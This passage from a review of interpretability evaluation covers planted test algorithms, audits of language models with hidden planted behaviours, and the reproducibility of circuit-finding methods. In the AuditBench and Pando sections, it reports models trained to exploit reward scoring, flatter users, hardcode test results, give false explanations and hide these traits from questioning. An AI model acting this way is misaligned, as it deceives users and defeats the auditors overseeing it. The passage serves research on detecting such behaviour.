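The counting program looks only for "x", so changing the other letters between "y" and "z" does not affect its count. The injected model almost always gets the count wrong after that change, so it is not running the program on those inputs. The bracket model departs from its program in the opposite direction, by generalising well to a kind of bracket that the program does not cover.

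Vergara-Browne and Soto accept that the model probably stops representing the program's variables on inputs far from the training data, but they still hope that injected algorithms can serve as ground truth for circuit-finding methods. For now, the labels look usable only on inputs close to the training data, and only after someone tests the intermediate steps.

### Language models with hidden behaviours

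Researchers now plant behaviours mostly in language models, usually to test auditing, the search for unwanted behaviour before a model goes into use. They call the planted models "model organisms", after the animals that biologists study in place of people. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective (exploiting flaws in the automatic scoring used in training) and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were among the techniques available. But people who know the answer cannot repeat the exercise, and one model is a small sample.

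AuditBench uses a software agent instead of people, and 56 models instead of one. Each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring one country's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues planted every behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, fine-tuning some models on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and others on invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to reveal the behaviour when asked, using two methods, one stricter than the other.

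The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and then submits ten guesses. A run counts as a success if any guess is right, so the score resembles recall, and wrong guesses don't lower it.

With nothing but a chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tools had another language model write many varied prompts, and reached between 52 and 58 per cent without looking inside the network. The interpretability tools did less well:

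- SAEs helped little overall. So did the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at a middle layer directly into scores for tokens.
- Activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, beat the chat interface on 8 of the 14 behaviours.
- Steering adds a chosen direction to the residual stream. One version did about as well as the oracles, but another, meant to make the model more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3 per cent because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

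How much these tools helped depended on the training. With the milder training against disclosure, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained on documents, but made almost no difference on models trained on demonstrations. With the stricter training, they lowered the rate by between 3 and 4 points on both kinds of model. Averaged over all tools, success ranged from 51.3 per cent on the easiest training combination to 22.2 per cent on the hardest.

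Some of the failures were due to the agent. With a model that writes code that hardcodes the expected test results, the SAE surfaced features for programming problems, but the agent then asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. With a model that is sceptical of AI regulation, by contrast, an SAE raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with the oracle and in 15 with each of two prompting tools. A more capable agent might get more out of the same tools.

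The planted behaviour itself needs checking, because if a model seldom shows it, an auditor who reports something else may not be wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that their Llama models all show the planted behaviour more often than the original model does. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter test to 13 AuditBench models, with Qwen3-14B as the control. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts and exceed the control by at least 20 percentage points. Seven of the 13 passed.

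### When asking the model is enough

A tool can also get credit for finding something that researchers could have learned by asking the model directly. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to separate what a tool adds from what asking would reveal. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a language model with two billion parameters to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. The correct decision follows a randomly generated rule that depends on one to four of those facts. A third of the models were also trained to explain the rule truthfully, a third were trained to give a false explanation, and a third were not trained to explain it.

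An agent sees ten decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and has to predict the model's other decisions. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool can add for an ideal agent:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2).

I is the information (in nats) that the tool's output adds about a new decision, beyond the ten examples and any explanation. If I is 0.02, an ideal agent gains at most 10 percentage points, and if I is zero, it gains nothing. A tool could still help real agents, which are not ideal, by making information they already have clearer.

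When the explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any interpretability tool. When they were false or absent, gradient-based methods improved accuracy by 3 to 5 points, while the logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues knew which facts were relevant, so they could also investigate why the tools differed. Gradient scores tracked which facts affected the decision, while the other tools' outputs mostly reflected which facts the prompt contained and their values, whether or not the rule used them.

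### Are planted behaviours easier to find than natural ones?

These tests matter for real systems only if planted behaviours resemble those that arise in ordinary training, and there is good evidence that many do not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 planted models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the differences in activations across the texts at each of the first five token positions. When converted into words, these averages often revealed the topic of the fine-tuning. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary". An agent with this information identified the general topic or aim in 91 per cent of the models, compared with 39 per cent for an agent that could only chat with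 them.

Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can reduce its error by becoming biased towards baking on every input. When they removed this bias, predictions got worse on the fine-tuning documents but improved on ordinary text in two of the three base models they tested. The kind of broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no trace. A tool could therefore do well on planted models by detecting a constant bias that natural behaviours may lack.

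To reduce the trace, they mixed unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. This made the trace much weaker, but in some models it also weakened the planted belief, so it was unclear whether the behaviour had become harder to detect or was just weaker.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in two small language models, and adjusted the training until the versions of each quirk appeared about equally often. Large differences in readability remained. Mixing in unrelated text had no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons using activation oracles, it lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and left it about the same in four.

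The most realistic of the seven methods, which worked the quirk into a stage of the model's original training, produced some of the least readable models, at least for activation oracles and steering. Copying a quirk into a different base model, by training that model on the first one's answers, also made the quirk harder to read on average. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in directly trained models and 16.3 per cent of the time in the copies. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the copies learn the quirk from ordinary-sounding answers and so don't pick up the odd style of the original training data.

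These results mostly support the view that standard planting makes the test too easy. Zhong and colleagues reply that a tool is unlikely to succeed in a harder setting if it fails in an easy one. Negative results would then apply to real systems even if positive ones did not.

That reply assumes planting never makes a behaviour harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) give reasons to doubt that assumption, because fine-tuning can damage a model. They tested 80 of the Pando models and found that the quality of their chat responses had fallen, on average, to 86 per cent of the original model's. Some had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" and gave no explanation when asked for one. Wang and colleagues retrained the models with a method that compares better and worse answers instead of imitating one answer, and this restored much of what they had lost.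 The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more the logit lens tended to improve at revealing its rule. Damage from fine-tuning may therefore explain some of the logit lens's poor results in Pando.

The direction of this relationship varies. Wang and colleagues also planted biases about patients in a language model that answers medical questions. A tool similar to the logit lens revealed more of the bias in race-biased models with better medical accuracy, but less of it in gender-biased models with better chat quality. They acknowledge that all these results are correlational.

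They recommend blending the fine-tuned weights with the original ones,

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_planted.

In one model, the bias was as frequent at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, and it became too weak only at 0.6 or below. Medical accuracy moved back towards the original model's as q fell. Szablewski and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data by default, because it made the models' written reasoning less like the original's in all six comparisons. Minder and colleagues had recommended mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, so there is no agreed method for making a planted model realistic. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that a tool should be tested on the same behaviour planted in many different ways.

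None of these studies compares a planted behaviour with a similar one that arose naturally. The closest substitute was to add a quirk during the original training, but only in one late stage and in models with about a billion parameters. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours from earlier stages to be even harder to detect, but they have not tested this. A direct comparison would need natural behaviours that researchers had already confirmed without using the tools under test.

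## Do shared tools and benchmarks make results reproducible?

Researchers call a result reproducible in at least three senses: rerunning the original code gives the original numbers; repeating the study with new prompts, or with different but equally reasonable settings, leads to the same conclusion; or, for a benchmark, following the published recipe produces new test cases as good as the first ones. Shared software and models help mainly with rerunning code. Even when the code reproduces the original numbers, the conclusion can still depend on the choice of prompts.

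### Shared libraries and models

To patch an activation, a researcher has to interrupt a model partway through its run. The code for this differs between models because their parts have different names. The TransformerLens library loads many kinds of open language model into one format, so the same line of code works on an attention head in GPT-2 or in Llama. nnsight keeps the model in its original form and lets the researcher read and edit activations during an ordinary run. With pyvene, a researcher describes an intervention in a configuration that others can load and repeat.

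These libraries let users intervene on a model but leave the design of the experiment to them. For years, researchers published each circuit-finding method in its own repository, with its own output format and built-in choice of ablation. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, which puts thirteen such methods behind one interface. Every run records the task, model, method, settings and scores, so another researcher can see which choices led to a circuit. The developers report that they have tested six of the methods on four families of models, and the other seven only on indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2.

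Results produced with a shared library also depend on its version and its bugs. CircuitKIT, for example, is built on TransformerLens. Seth and colleagues verified it against release 2.18 and have not yet added support for version 3. A paper that names a library but not the release may therefore omit information needed to rerun its experiments. Benchmarks have versions too. A score "on InterpBench" could refer to the 16 models in the original experiments or to the full 86, and the later models were trained with a modified procedure.

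Public code does not always run, either. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) used a circuit-finding library that Miller, Chughtai and Saunders released with a 2024 paper. One of the library's seven documented discovery objectives crashed in all 220 configurations on the IOI task because the code tried to compute a squared error against an integer label. Mahale left the bug in place and reported the results as missing.

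Common models also help by giving everyone the same weights to study. Researchers have already analysed some of GPT-2 small's circuits by hand, and the model is small enough to patch every connection. The Pythia models come with checkpoints saved during training, which let researchers study when a mechanism appears. Google's Gemma models have public SAEs, so researchers can compare features without training their own. But methods may end up suited to a few familiar cases. For seven of CircuitKIT's thirteen methods, the only evidence that they work comes from one task in one old model.

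### A common benchmark for trained models

Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 to let researchers compare methods on the same terms. It has two tracks. In the circuit track, a method ranks components or connections, and MIB scores the resulting circuits by how well they preserve the model's behaviour. In the causal-variable track, the researcher hypothesises an algorithm and chooses a variable in it, such as the digit carried in an addition. The method must locate that variable in the model, and MIB tests the proposed location with interchange interventions.

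The tasks include IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and the trained models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues keep part of the test data private so that nobody can tune a method to it. In the circuit track, the best methods either estimate importance from gradients, as EAP-IG does, or learn masks. In the causal-variable track, the best method was distributed alignment search, which uses interventions to learn the relevant directions. SAE features did no better in that track than the model's own neurons.

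MIB's trained models have no known circuits, so a high score on them means only that a circuit preserves the model's behaviour. Mueller and colleagues therefore added a semi-synthetic model from InterpBench, where they could also check a circuit's connections against the known ones. This model is a small part of the benchmark, and the check is limited by InterpBench's labels.

The 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop ran a shared task based on MIB, which gave entrants the same data and scoring rules. Mondorf and colleagues combined the outputs of several circuit-finding methods. Nikankin and colleagues repeatedly resampled the prompts and favoured connections whose scores stayed consistent. Because the baselines were public, neither team had to reimplement competing methods to compare against them.

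A common scoring rule makes scores comparable, but the ranking could change under a different rule. In Tan and colleagues' comparison on InterpBench, counting every threshold instead of MIB's ten circuit sizes changed which method came first. Even with a common rule, they had to decide how to turn connection scores into circuits. For each method, they used validation data to choose between keeping the top-ranked connections and running a greedy search backwards, and between raw scores and absolute values.

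### Following InterpBench's recipe

A method for building test models is useful if other researchers can use it to build more. Tan and colleagues tried to build more because their own method learns from known circuits and needed more examples. They compiled 30 programs from TracrBench and used SIIT to train a network to follow each compiled circuit. They then reloaded each network from its saved weights and compared its outputs with the program's on new inputs.

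| Result | Programs |
|---|---|
| The trained network failed the check | 21 |
| The program did not compile within the time limit | 1 |
| The trained network passed | 8 |

This check is less demanding than the one Gupta and colleagues used for their main models, because it tests only outputs, without interventions. The 21 networks that failed it did not reliably do their task, which is a more basic problem than a slightly wrong circuit.

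It is unclear whether SIIT itself or the settings used caused the failures. SIIT is sensitive to its loss weights and, on some tasks, to the random seed, so if Tan and colleagues used the same settings for all 30 programs, more tuning might have prevented many of the failures. The programs may also have been harder than those in InterpBench, which already contains 59 of TracrBench's 121 programs. If those 59 were the ones that trained well, the remaining 62 would tend to be the difficult ones.

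Retraining some of the released InterpBench models with the settings used for the new ones could help show why the new ones failed. If the retrained models also failed, the settings would be at fault; otherwise, the new programs would be the more likely cause. Until then, anyone extending the benchmark will probably need to tune the training and discard many of the resulting models.

Tan and colleagues also examined the 84 released models derived from programs and found that one was defective. When the query, key and value inputs of each head are merged, as InterpBench's scoring requires, 56 of the others contain only eight different circuits. This is plausible because many of the programs need only a single MLP block. For example, a program that squares every number can have the same circuit as one that halves every number.

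The duplicates still have different weights, so they test whether a method works on different networks. But they distort averages. Suppose a method scores 0.99 on the 56 models that share eight circuits and 0.80 on the other 27 working models. Its average over all 83 is 0.93. If each circuit counts once, the average is 0.84.

The duplicates are a bigger problem for a method that learns from examples than for an agent that has to explain the network in words. The method could memorise a circuit in training and be tested on it again, which is why Tan and colleagues used only 33 of the 84 models. An agent must still say whether the MLP block squares or halves its input, even if it has seen the same circuit before.

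### The same task with different prompts

Researchers cannot check a circuit found in a trained model against a known correct answer, but they can check whether they find the same circuit twice. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample. The effect of patching a connection varies from prompt to prompt. Researchers want the average effect, μ, over all prompts of a given kind, but they have only n of those prompts, so they average over these and keep the connections with the largest averages.

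How reliable this is depends on how much the effect varies between prompts, which Méloux and colleagues measure with the coefficient of variation,

CV = σ / |μ|,

where σ is the standard deviation. They patched every connection in GPT-2 small individually, without any approximation, and the CV was often about 0.5. With EAP's gradient-based estimates, it often exceeded 1. The effect of a connection therefore really does vary between prompts, and the approximation adds to the variation.

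The relative error of an average is roughly CV/√n, where CV is the coefficient of variation and n is the number of prompts. With 100 prompts, that is 5 per cent for a CV of 0.5 and 10 per cent for a CV of 1. Errors of this size can change which connections a circuit includes, because each connection is either kept or left out depending on a cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.100, two connections with true averages of 0.095 and 0.105 can easily swap places from one sample to the next. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections, so many may lie near any cutoff.

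Méloux and colleagues then studied whole circuits on three tasks in three models: GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B, and the version of that Llama model trained to follow instructions. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits with 100 connections each, 72 of them shared, have an index of 72/128, or 0.56. They also measured how often a circuit's answer differed from the full model's.

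| What changed between runs | Average overlap | Answers that differed from the full model's |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts redrawn with replacement from one dataset | 0.56 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same general kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

The rows are not fully comparable because the paraphrasing test left out subject–verb agreement, one of the three tasks. In the instruction-trained Llama model, circuits for that task got about three-quarters of the answers wrong, so leaving it out probably lowers the error in the last row.

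Circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, and instruction training made little difference. If this trend continues in larger models, GPT-2 small, the field's favourite test model, makes circuits look more stable than they are in those models. Seth and colleagues, however, describe EAP and two related methods as highly stable when the data are resampled. The two teams may have measured different things. CircuitKIT's standard example scores whole components, and a model has far fewer components than connections, so there are fewer chances to confuse one with another.

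Changing the method's settings had larger effects. Méloux and colleagues ran seven variants of EAP on the instruction-trained Llama model and compared each circuit with the most typical one. On IOI, the lowest overlap was 0.07, from two circuits of nine and six connections that shared only one. This low overlap is less concerning because all seven circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69 per cent of prompts, and there is little reason to expect circuits that fail at the task to agree.

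The results are more troubling on a second task, in which the model has to complete a sentence with a later year. Six of the seven variants produced circuits that were about equally good, disagreeing with the model on 19 or 20 per cent of prompts, but their overlap with the typical circuit fell as low as 0.09. A researcher who ran only one variant would not have known that another would select different connections.

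Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from the problem that several circuits may explain a behaviour equally well. More data can reduce sampling error, but it can't show which of several equally well-fitting explanations is right. Their results are consistent with both problems. They recommend rerunning a method on at least 100 resampled datasets and reporting the overlap, and they tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8. They also note that their measure treats all connections alike, so it could hide a stable core surrounded by connections that change from one resample to the next.

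### The same model with different analysts

A circuit's faithfulness score partly reflects how researchers choose to ablate the network. Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that seemingly insignificant details of the ablation can change the score considerably. According to Seth and colleagues, changing the type of ablation can even reverse the ranking of methods.

Mahale asked what happens when several such choices vary at once. The question matters for regulation because the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how their systems work, and such a document is of little use if a second competent analyst would have written an incompatible one. Mahale varied seven choices in analyzing IOI in GPT-2 small: the discovery objective, the type of ablation, the corrupted inputs, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random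 sample of prompts. Every option came from published code, and Mahale registered the analysis plan before the main run.

This gave 15,840 working combinations. No circuit met the size rule in 8,279 of them, which left 7,561 circuits. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim about which layers contribute most and how many components are involved.

| Comparison | Pairs of analyses with different claims |
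|---|---|
| All seven choices free to vary | 73% |
| Same evaluation metric | 59% |
| Same circuit size, and the claim mentions only the layers | 27% |

The most common claim, made for 41 per cent of the circuits, was that the behaviour depends on many components, mainly in early layers. The second most common, made for 28 per cent, was the incompatible claim that the behaviour depends on a few components, mainly in late layers.

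Circuit size explains much of the disagreement. Mahale reports that the median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their connections, but the circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. A circuit of 10 and a circuit of 10,000 cannot have a Jaccard index above 0.001, even if one contains the other, and such pairs make up about 18 per cent of the total. The last figure in the table is therefore the fairest. Random circuits of matching sizes disagreed about the layers in 38 per cent of pairs, so the methods did find something, though perhaps less than hoped.

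One objection is that the circuits may differ in structure but carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports cases of this kind. Mahale replies that the circuits did not get the same examples right, because their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.015, barely above chance. This reply is not conclusive. The smallest circuits were right on only about half of the examples, so they hardly did the task at all. The largest were right on about 95 per cent, so a low kappa there means only that their few mistakes fell on different examples, which could easily happen with two circuits that share the same core.

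Mahale's study covers one task in one small model. A repeat on Pythia-160M is planned, with the criteria for success already fixed.

Even comparing two finished circuits involves choices. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. Because they wrote the proof rules, they knew how each compound task broke down into simple ones, though not how the networks would solve it. They asked whether an ordinary network and one with 75 per cent of its weights fixed at zero used the same circuit.

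The answer depended on what Sheng and Fu compared. They found low overlap between groups of connections, sometimes close to that of a random baseline. Overlap between the top ten attention heads was much higher, but it fell sharply once they broke ties at random. Ties can inflate the overlap. Suppose three heads in each network have distinct high scores, with no head in common between the networks, and all the other heads are tied. If the software fills the remaining seven places in order of head number, both lists will probably contain nearly the same seven heads, even though these score no higher than the other tied heads.

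Some of their conclusions held up better. The ranking of circuits by relative size across training conditions stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or changed how they represented attention heads. They also found that some components belonged to the circuit for a compound task but not to the circuits for its simple parts. They tested the causal role of these components directly, without relying on the overlap between two lists, by ablating them in the sparse network. This reduced accuracy on the compound tasks and left accuracy on the simple ones largely intact.

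### How much of the variation is a problem?

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) respond to these findings by separating three kinds of variation. They conclude that one can be reduced, one is mostly harmless and one is a serious obstacle.

The first is the change in a circuit when the prompts are resampled. Wu and colleagues trace part of it to a flaw in EAP-IG, which multiplies an average gradient by the total change in the activation a. This gives every step between the corrupted and clean inputs the same weight, even if the activation moved a long way in one step and hardly at all in the next. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by the movement in its own step:

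score = Σₖ (∂M/∂a)ₖ × (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ),

where M is the measure of the model's performance. Suppose M rises by 1 for each unit of a until a reaches 3, and then stays flat. In two steps, a goes from 0 to 3 and then from 3 to 4. The gradients at the start of the steps are 1 and 0.

| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 3 − 0 | 3 |
| EAP-IG | 4 × (1 + 0)/2 | 2 |
| CEAP | 1 × 3 + 0 × 1 | 3 |

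Wu and colleagues prove that when the effects of several branches add up, CEAP's scoring rule always ranks the branches by their true effects, while EAP-IG's may not. They tested both methods on two sizes of GPT-2 and two of Pythia, drawing four sets of 1,000 prompts for each task. CEAP's circuits overlapped across these sets at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, and were no less faithful. Because Wu and colleagues handled each sentence template separately and used larger samples, their overlaps are not directly comparable with those of Méloux and colleagues.

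The harmless kind is the variation in faithfulness from one prompt to the next, which Miller and colleagues had pointed out. Wu and colleagues define unfaithfulness as

U = |1 − Q_circuit / Q_model|,

where Q is the change in the output when the input goes from corrupted to clean. On one prompt, U was about 20. Such values can come from a very small denominator, as two invented cases show.

| | Q_model | Q_circuit | Gap | U |
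|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong response | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| Weak response | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 20 |

The circuit is equally far from the model in both cases, but U is 100 times larger in the second. In the experiments, the extreme values occurred mostly on prompts to which the full model barely responded. Wu and colleagues advise against comparing this score between prompts. It can still show how a circuit improves as it grows, though it can change erratically on a single prompt. In one case it was 0.27 for a circuit with 31 connections and about 80 for a larger one.

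A serious reproducibility problem appears when the wording of the prompts changes. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost nothing, although circuits within each group overlapped substantially. Circuits also depended on the template in the other tasks they examined.

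This seems to contradict the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrased prompts. One likely reason is that averaging over a mixture of prompts hides differences between templates that show up when each prompt has its own circuit. Méloux and colleagues also did not paraphrase the agreement task, where the split was clear.

If the model uses different circuits for different wordings, better statistics will not produce a single circuit for the task. Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit may be unattainable, because nobody can list every way of phrasing a task. In one example, they patched a circuit found on one prompt to make the model favour plural verbs, but on another prompt the patch made it favour singular verbs. They also tested networks trained to have few nonzero weights, hoping that this would force the networks to reuse one circuit. Circuits for different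 templates overlapped more as sparsity increased, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks, so the networks may have been using the same few components for everything.

### Guaranteeing a stable circuit

Researchers can also keep only the parts of a circuit that remain when the data changes. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) does this with a procedure that works with any circuit-finding method.

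1. It makes 1,000 reduced copies of the dataset, deleting each example with probability p.
2. It runs the circuit-finding method on every copy.
3. It includes a component or connection if more than a share τ of the runs selected it, and excludes it if more than τ left it out. Otherwise it abstains, and the item stays out of the final circuit.

(The procedure also allows for the error that comes from using only 1,000 copies.) Anani and colleagues prove that, with 99.9 per cent confidence, each firm decision stays the same after any r additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

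r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋.

The brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, their usual setting for image classifiers, the ratio is 1.17, so the guarantee covers only one change. Deleting 99 per cent of the examples would raise r to 59, but the method would then have to find a circuit from the remaining 1 per cent, which requires a large dataset.

On three language tasks in GPT-2 small, the certified circuits were as accurate as those EAP-IG found by itself and had 38 to 75 per cent fewer connections. Storing intermediate results kept the running time to about 2.4 times that of a single run. For image classifiers, Anani and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 83 to 95 per cent, above the full model's 78. This figure needs care because they tested each class's circuit only on images of that class, so a circuit that gave the same class for every image could score 100 per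 cent.

The guarantee covers only changes in the examples, not changes in the type of ablation or the evaluation metric, both of which Mahale varied. Other researchers have certified different properties. Hadad and colleagues (2026), for instance, prove that a fixed circuit remains faithful under small changes to the input, but Anani and colleagues note that this requires exact verification, which limits the method to small networks.

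A circuit can be stable and still be wrong. In the four-unit XOR network, ACDC finds the same half of the mechanism whenever it tests the connections in the same order, so certification could approve that half with full confidence. Anani and colleagues tested the certification procedure on GPT-2 and image classifiers, whose true connections are unknown. Running it on InterpBench models, where they are known, would show how often the certified connections are correct.

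## Does success on a simple model predict success on a large trained one?

Researchers test methods on models with known circuits because they want to use the same methods on models whose circuits nobody knows. Lindner and colleagues call such a test a minimum bar that a method should clear, but say that clearing it does not validate the method. Gupta and colleagues make the stronger claim that a method that cannot recover accurate circuits in InterpBench will not give faithful results on leading language models.

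That claim assumes that whatever makes a method fail on a small model is also present in a large one. Lindner and colleagues mention a possible exception, a method that relies on something real models have and compiled models lack. To see how much this matters, suppose that 20 of 100 methods would work on a large model. A fair test passes 19 of those 20 and, because it is easy, 48 of the other 80. A flawed test has an artefact that makes half of the 20 good methods fail.

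| Result | Methods that would work | Methods that would not | Share that would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the fair test | 19 | 48 | 28% |
| Fail the fair test | 1 | 32 | 3% |
| Pass the flawed test | 10 | 48 | 17% |
| Fail the flawed test | 10 | 32 | 24% |

Passing the fair test raises the probability that a method works on a large trained model only from 20 to 28 per cent, because most of the methods that don't work also pass. Failing it is almost conclusive evidence that a method won't work. On the flawed test, methods that fail are slightly more likely to work than methods that pass.

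Edge attribution patching (EAP) may be a real case of this. It scores low on the InterpBench models, and Gupta and colleagues suspect that the models' very small gradients are the cause. A language model is often unsure of the next word, so its gradients need not be that small. If Gupta and colleagues are right, EAP's low scores reflect how the test models were made more than how well EAP would do on other models.

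A method's failure on a simple model is convincing evidence that it will fail on large models when researchers know the cause and can find it in large models too. For example, ACDC discards one of two connections that carry the same signal. Language models also contain redundant paths, so researchers have good reason to expect ACDC to make the same mistake on them.

### What small models leave out

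Most of the differences between test models and language models make the test too easy, but they do so for different methods.

| Present in language models, mostly missing from test models | Methods that could score too well without it |
|---|---|
| Scale | Methods that test connections one at a time, which may be too slow for a large model |
| Superposition | Methods that read single neurons, dimensions or weights |
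| Many tasks in the same components | Methods that mostly detect whether a component is in use |
| Redundant paths | Methods that ablate one component at a time |
| Layer normalisation | Methods that add up separate contributions to the residual stream |

A method may do well on a simple model only because the model has a single task. Suppose a method ranks components by how active they are. In a model that only counts letters, the active components are mostly the ones that count letters, so the method does well. In a language model, nearly every component is active for some reason, so the same ranking would be useless.

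Layer normalisation causes trouble because it makes components' contributions depend on one another. Suppose one component writes 3 into the residual stream and another writes 4 in a perpendicular direction. The vector has length 5, so after dividing by the length, the next block reads 0.6 and 0.8. If a researcher zeroes the component that wrote the 4, the length drops to 3 and the block reads 1 and 0. The first reading rises from 0.6 to 1 even though that component's output did not change. In a Tracr model, which has no layer normalisation, it would have stayed at 3.

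Superposition affects weights as well as activations. A paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes "interference weights", which link features that have no useful connection. If the directions of two features have a cosine similarity of 0.1, a component that reads one will also pick up a tenth of the other, so the weights will appear to link them even if the two never occur in the same text. Tracr's variables are perpendicular, so a method that reads programs from compiled weights never has to tell these false links from real ones.

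How unrealistic this makes the test models depends on how much superposition language models have. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons in ordinary language models are as sparse a set of features as those found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and trace circuits directly on the neurons. If that holds up, a test model with one concept per neuron is less artificial than it seems.

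A lack of superposition can also make a test unfair to a method. If an SAE did badly on a model without overlapping features, that would be weak evidence against SAEs.

### When several explanations pass the same tests

Even a fair test needs a correct answer to score against, and there may be more than one. Statisticians call a model identifiable if data can determine a single set of parameters. In their 2025 study of XOR networks, Méloux and colleagues asked whether explanations are identifiable in a similar sense, with only one explanation meeting the field's usual criteria.

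They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They then searched it exhaustively, first for circuits, which are parts of the network that still computed XOR when they removed the rest. They found 85 circuits, and for each one they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates.

A neuron can often be read in several ways. For example, a neuron that outputs the sum of its two binary inputs computes OR if an output of 1 or 2 counts as "on", and AND if only 2 does. The circuits had 535.8 consistent readings each on average, for a total of about 45,500 explanations of one tiny network.

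Méloux and colleagues also started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps, checking each candidate with interchange interventions. For both algorithms, they found assignments of steps to neurons that scored perfectly, 159 in total.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. No network had only one circuit with only one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to four gates. Single-task test models may therefore have more competing explanations than language models do.

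These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that larger ones may behave differently. But they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale should show why.

Preferring the smallest circuit does not solve it. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes whose values the network combines with XOR. The nodes compute

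v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0,

where ⊕ stands for XOR. Equal values cancel, so the output is always x₂. The following circuits all reproduce it exactly.

| Circuit | In what sense it is minimal |
|---|---|
| v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ | Removing at least one of the nodes (v₁) breaks it |
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | Removing any single node breaks it, but removing v₂ and v₃ together does not |
| v₂, v₄ | Removing any node or group of nodes breaks it |
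| v₁ | No smaller circuit works |

Different search procedures guarantee different kinds of minimality, so two sound procedures can return circuits that share no nodes. The smallest circuit, v₁, describes the network's output but not its whole computation, because it leaves out four nodes whose values change with the input and happen to cancel.

Every weight in a compiled model comes from the program, so there is one correct answer to which parts contribute to the output. However, several different sets of parts may each be enough to produce that output. A method that returns only one of these sets, such as units A and B in the four-unit XOR network, should score lower if its result is presented as a description of the whole network.

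The evidence that a model has only one correct explanation is weaker for the semi-synthetic models in InterpBench. Gupta and colleagues validated them with interchange interventions, the kind of test that two different XOR algorithms passed in the same network. A score of 100 per cent shows that the network is consistent with the program, but another program might also score 100 per cent. The strictness loss helps determine which components are involved, but not how they work internally. For example, an MLP block that squares its input could use a lookup table or a rough curve, and would pass either way.

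In InterpBench, the list of components is probably close to the only correct one, but the description of what they do may be one of several correct ones.

### An arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B

There is little direct evidence on whether results carry over, because collecting it requires running the same method on a test model and on a trained model that someone has already analysed. Khan and colleagues tested HyVE, their agent that explains components one at a time, on 84 InterpBench models. They then gave it a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B that other researchers had published in 2025.

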